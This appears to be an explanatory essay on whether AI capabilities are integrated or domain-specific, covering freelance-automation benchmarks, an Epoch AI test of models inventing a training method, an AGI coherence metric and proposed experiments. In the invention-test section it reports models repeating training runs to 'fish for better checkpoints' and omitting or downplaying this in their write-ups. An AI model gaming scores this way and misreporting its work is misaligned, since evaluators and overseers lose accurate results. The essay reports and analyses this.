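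Others questioned the evidence that more capable models integrate their skills better. Some of it came from experiments in which models correctly described habits they had learned in training, which might mean that they could also describe their methods and use them in other domains. One critic replied that this would happen only if a model could describe many of its methods and act on those descriptions, and if the methods worked in other domains. The experiments also covered only GPT-4o and Llama 3, so they couldn't show that integration improves with capability.

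Another dispute was about whether OpenAI's o3, which was very good at working out where a photograph was taken, had picked up this skill without specific training. Photographs with locations attached are easy to find, so OpenAI could easily have trained it on the task. And earlier models without o3's training in reasoning were almost as good.

A model that programs well can blur the distinction between narrow and general AI. If asked to schedule 500 deliveries, it might write a small program that only schedules deliveries. That program is a narrow tool, but the ability to write a suitable one for almost any problem is very general.

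The distinction matters for safety because, if skills are integrated, training a model in programming could also make it better at planning, persuasion and hiding its intentions. Developers would then have more reason to worry about misalignment, meaning that the model pursues goals they didn't intend. If skills are attached instead, a model could be superhuman at programming without being unusually good at deceiving the people who oversee it.

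Which account is right also affects how fast AI might progress. Some forecasts of very rapid progress assume an AI that is extremely good at AI research will soon be extremely good at other things. Defenders of these forecasts argue that long research projects teach skills useful in any long project, and that an AI able to learn from very little data could quickly learn whatever other skills it needed. If the AI's skills were tied to the domain it was trained in, it might still speed up AI research enormously, but companies would need to train it separately for law, medicine or sales.

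Some participants in the discussion doubted that this explains why people disagree about the risks. They accepted the description of current models but suspected that the more important question is how much attached skills can achieve on their own, especially in science.

### Two in five freelance projects

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 categories on the freelancing site Upwork, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

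The best agent completed 2.5% of projects to this standard in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 less than eight months later, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

These figures show very fast but fairly steady progress, not a sudden threshold. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rose about sevenfold in the first eight months and a little under fourfold in roughly the next five, which is around 30% a month in both periods.

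Some of the gain came from changes outside the models. The Center for AI Safety gave its agents professional software, larger budgets and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. This critic does one of the coordinator's jobs, and the researchers found that it improved results. They don't report how much it added on its own, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better models and how much from better organisation.

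Longer projects were no harder for the agents. They could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music. This favours the specialist-collection view, on which success depends mainly on whether the agent has the right skills. If coordination were the main obstacle, we would expect success to fall as projects got longer, because there would be more to plan and keep consistent. However, this result is only modest evidence against the vertical account, because a long project can consist of one skill used many times.

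The early failures suggest that both skill and coordination were lacking. About 46% of failed projects were poorly done, 36% were incomplete, and 15% had parts that didn't match, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. Some projects had more than one of these problems.

The overall rise to 41.3% doesn't favour any of the four views, because developers could have achieved it by adding specialists, strengthening links, improving coordination or building a better learner. The figure also doesn't show whether a model completed about two-fifths of the projects in every category, or nearly all of them in some categories and none in others.

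### Inventing a training method

Most freelance projects resemble earlier ones, so inventing something is a harder test. The research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to develop a better way of training a language model after pretraining, and gave each 3,000 hours of GPU time. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the models' results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

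Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. When the researchers compared the methods after similar training times and excluded gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Owen (2026), in the full report of the same title, gives a figure of 2% for Fable 5, which is no real improvement.

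Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, so that a useless method could get a better score by luck. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", which are versions of the model saved during training. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them.

This result counts against the idea that models in mid-2026 could freely adapt their vast knowledge to a new problem. The specialist-collection view explains it most easily, since neither model had a ready-made method for this invention. But the result doesn't show what would make a model better at inventing. Supporters of the horizontal account can blame weak links between ideas, while supporters of the vertical account can cite the misleading repeats as a failure of checking.

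Carrying out a known idea was also difficult. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out later, had probably learned about the human method in training, but neither matched it. Astra got the best score by partly reconstructing the method, and Fable 5.1 tried to use it but gave up after several failed experiments.

Models do better when someone else supplies the problem and another agent writes the code. In this setup, Sherburn found that Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing for experiments as the best human expert on each problem. The size of the saving is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37 times. The setup is hierarchical because one agent directs another, but we can't tell how much the division of labour helped without results for a model doing both jobs.

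Models still do poorly at more open-ended research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both sets of results. Together, these tests suggest that models are much better at well-defined parts of research than at research as a whole. The vertical account would predict this of a system with good skills and a poor coordinator. The same gap would also appear if choosing a question and interpreting the results were just skills with little training data.

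### What counts as generally capable?

A system can be close to general intelligence by one measure and far from it by another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that strength in one ability shouldn't make up for near-total failure in another. He combines n scores, s<sub>1</sub> to s<sub>n</sub>, using the formula

M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>)/n)<sup>1/p</sup>.

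When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and it is the harmonic mean when p is −1. The lower p is, the more a weak ability pulls down the mean. The table shows the effect on four imaginary systems.

| Scores on four abilities | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 10 | 70 | 52 | 30 |
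| 100, 100, 100, 10 | 77.5 | 56 | 31 |
| 90, 90, 90, 20 | 72.5 | 62 | 48 |
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The system with scores of 90, 90, 90 and 10 scores higher than the even system on the arithmetic mean but lower on the other two means. If each ability is equally easy to raise by 10 points, a developer who wants a higher arithmetic mean should raise the three strong scores to 100. For either of the other means, improving the weak ability is much better.

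Fourati's main measure averages M<sub>p</sub> over every p from −1 to 1. He applies it to scores that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues gave two OpenAI models on ten abilities. GPT-5 has an arithmetic mean of 58% but scores 24% on Fourati's measure. For GPT-4, the figures are 27% and 7%.

GPT-5's low result depends heavily on one score, a zero for storing new long-term memories. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using one hundredth instead would have raised the result to about 40% without any improvement in the model's memory.

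The choice of mean also partly assumes an answer to where general intelligence comes from. If abilities depend on one another, as both the horizontal and vertical accounts suggest, one severe weakness can impair performance on many tasks, so it should count heavily. If a system is a collection of independent specialists, a weakness in one needn't make the others worse, and the arithmetic mean is more reasonable. Fourati's evidence that abilities reinforce one another is the positive manifold, which has other possible explanations. He accepts that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

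A model can do most of a job and still not do it well enough to replace the person, so the standard used to judge it matters a lot. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, then tested six models, including the newer versions of both, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

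The Remote Labor Index has a similar limit. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that its projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. Somebody has already worked out what the client wants and collected the files. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that AI could do a freelancer's whole job, which includes those tasks and recognizing when a change the client calls small requires redoing the work.

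The best models are still uneven too, but the gaps can be modest. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering on Epoch AI's scales, while Fable 5.1 scores 167 for software engineering. These scales cover subjects that developers train for heavily, so they provide little evidence of how uneven the models are across everything else.

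### Experiments that could separate the views

**Learning invented domains.** Researchers could train a small model from scratch on several artificial games and codes, so that ordinary text wouldn't help. They would then count how many examples it needed to learn three new domains, compared with an untrained copy. One would share a hidden structure with a familiar domain, another would combine two familiar skills, and the last would have no particular connection to the earlier training. The views predict different savings:

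| View | Shared structure | Combined skills | No particular connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal account | Large | Small | None |
| Vertical account | Small | Large | None |
| Specialist-collection view | Small | Small | None |
| General-learner view | Large | Large | Large |

The last row assumes that training improves how the model learns. If a general learner had a good learning method from the start, the untrained copy would also learn all three domains quickly, leaving little room for training to improve its learning. A small model might also behave differently from a large one, so researchers would need to repeat the experiment at several sizes.

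To test whether a superhuman skill is attached to a large model rather than integrated, researchers could train a much smaller model only on the large model's answers in that domain. If the small model matched the large one at the skill but stayed weak at everything else, the skill would at least be separable. It could still be integrated in the large model, since a skill can also exist on its own in a small program, as superhuman chess does. So the researchers should also measure how fast the large model learns several distant domains before and after it acquires the skill. If the skill is integrated, the model should learn some of them faster afterwards.

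**Helping a model invent.** Epoch AI's invention test could show what models lack if researchers gave copies of the same model different kinds of help. One copy would get a coordinator that set intermediate goals and rejected any result that didn't hold up in a repeat run. Another would get notes on ideas from other fields, including one idea with the same structure as the missing invention. A third would get a specialist model trained to run machine-learning experiments, and a fourth would get no help. Each of the four would have the same total computing budget.

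The result would favour the vertical account if the coordinator helped most, and the horizontal account if the notes did. If only the specialist helped, the problem would probably be a missing skill. Researchers would need to repeat the test with several human inventions too recent to be in the model's training data, because any single invention might happen to suit one kind of help.
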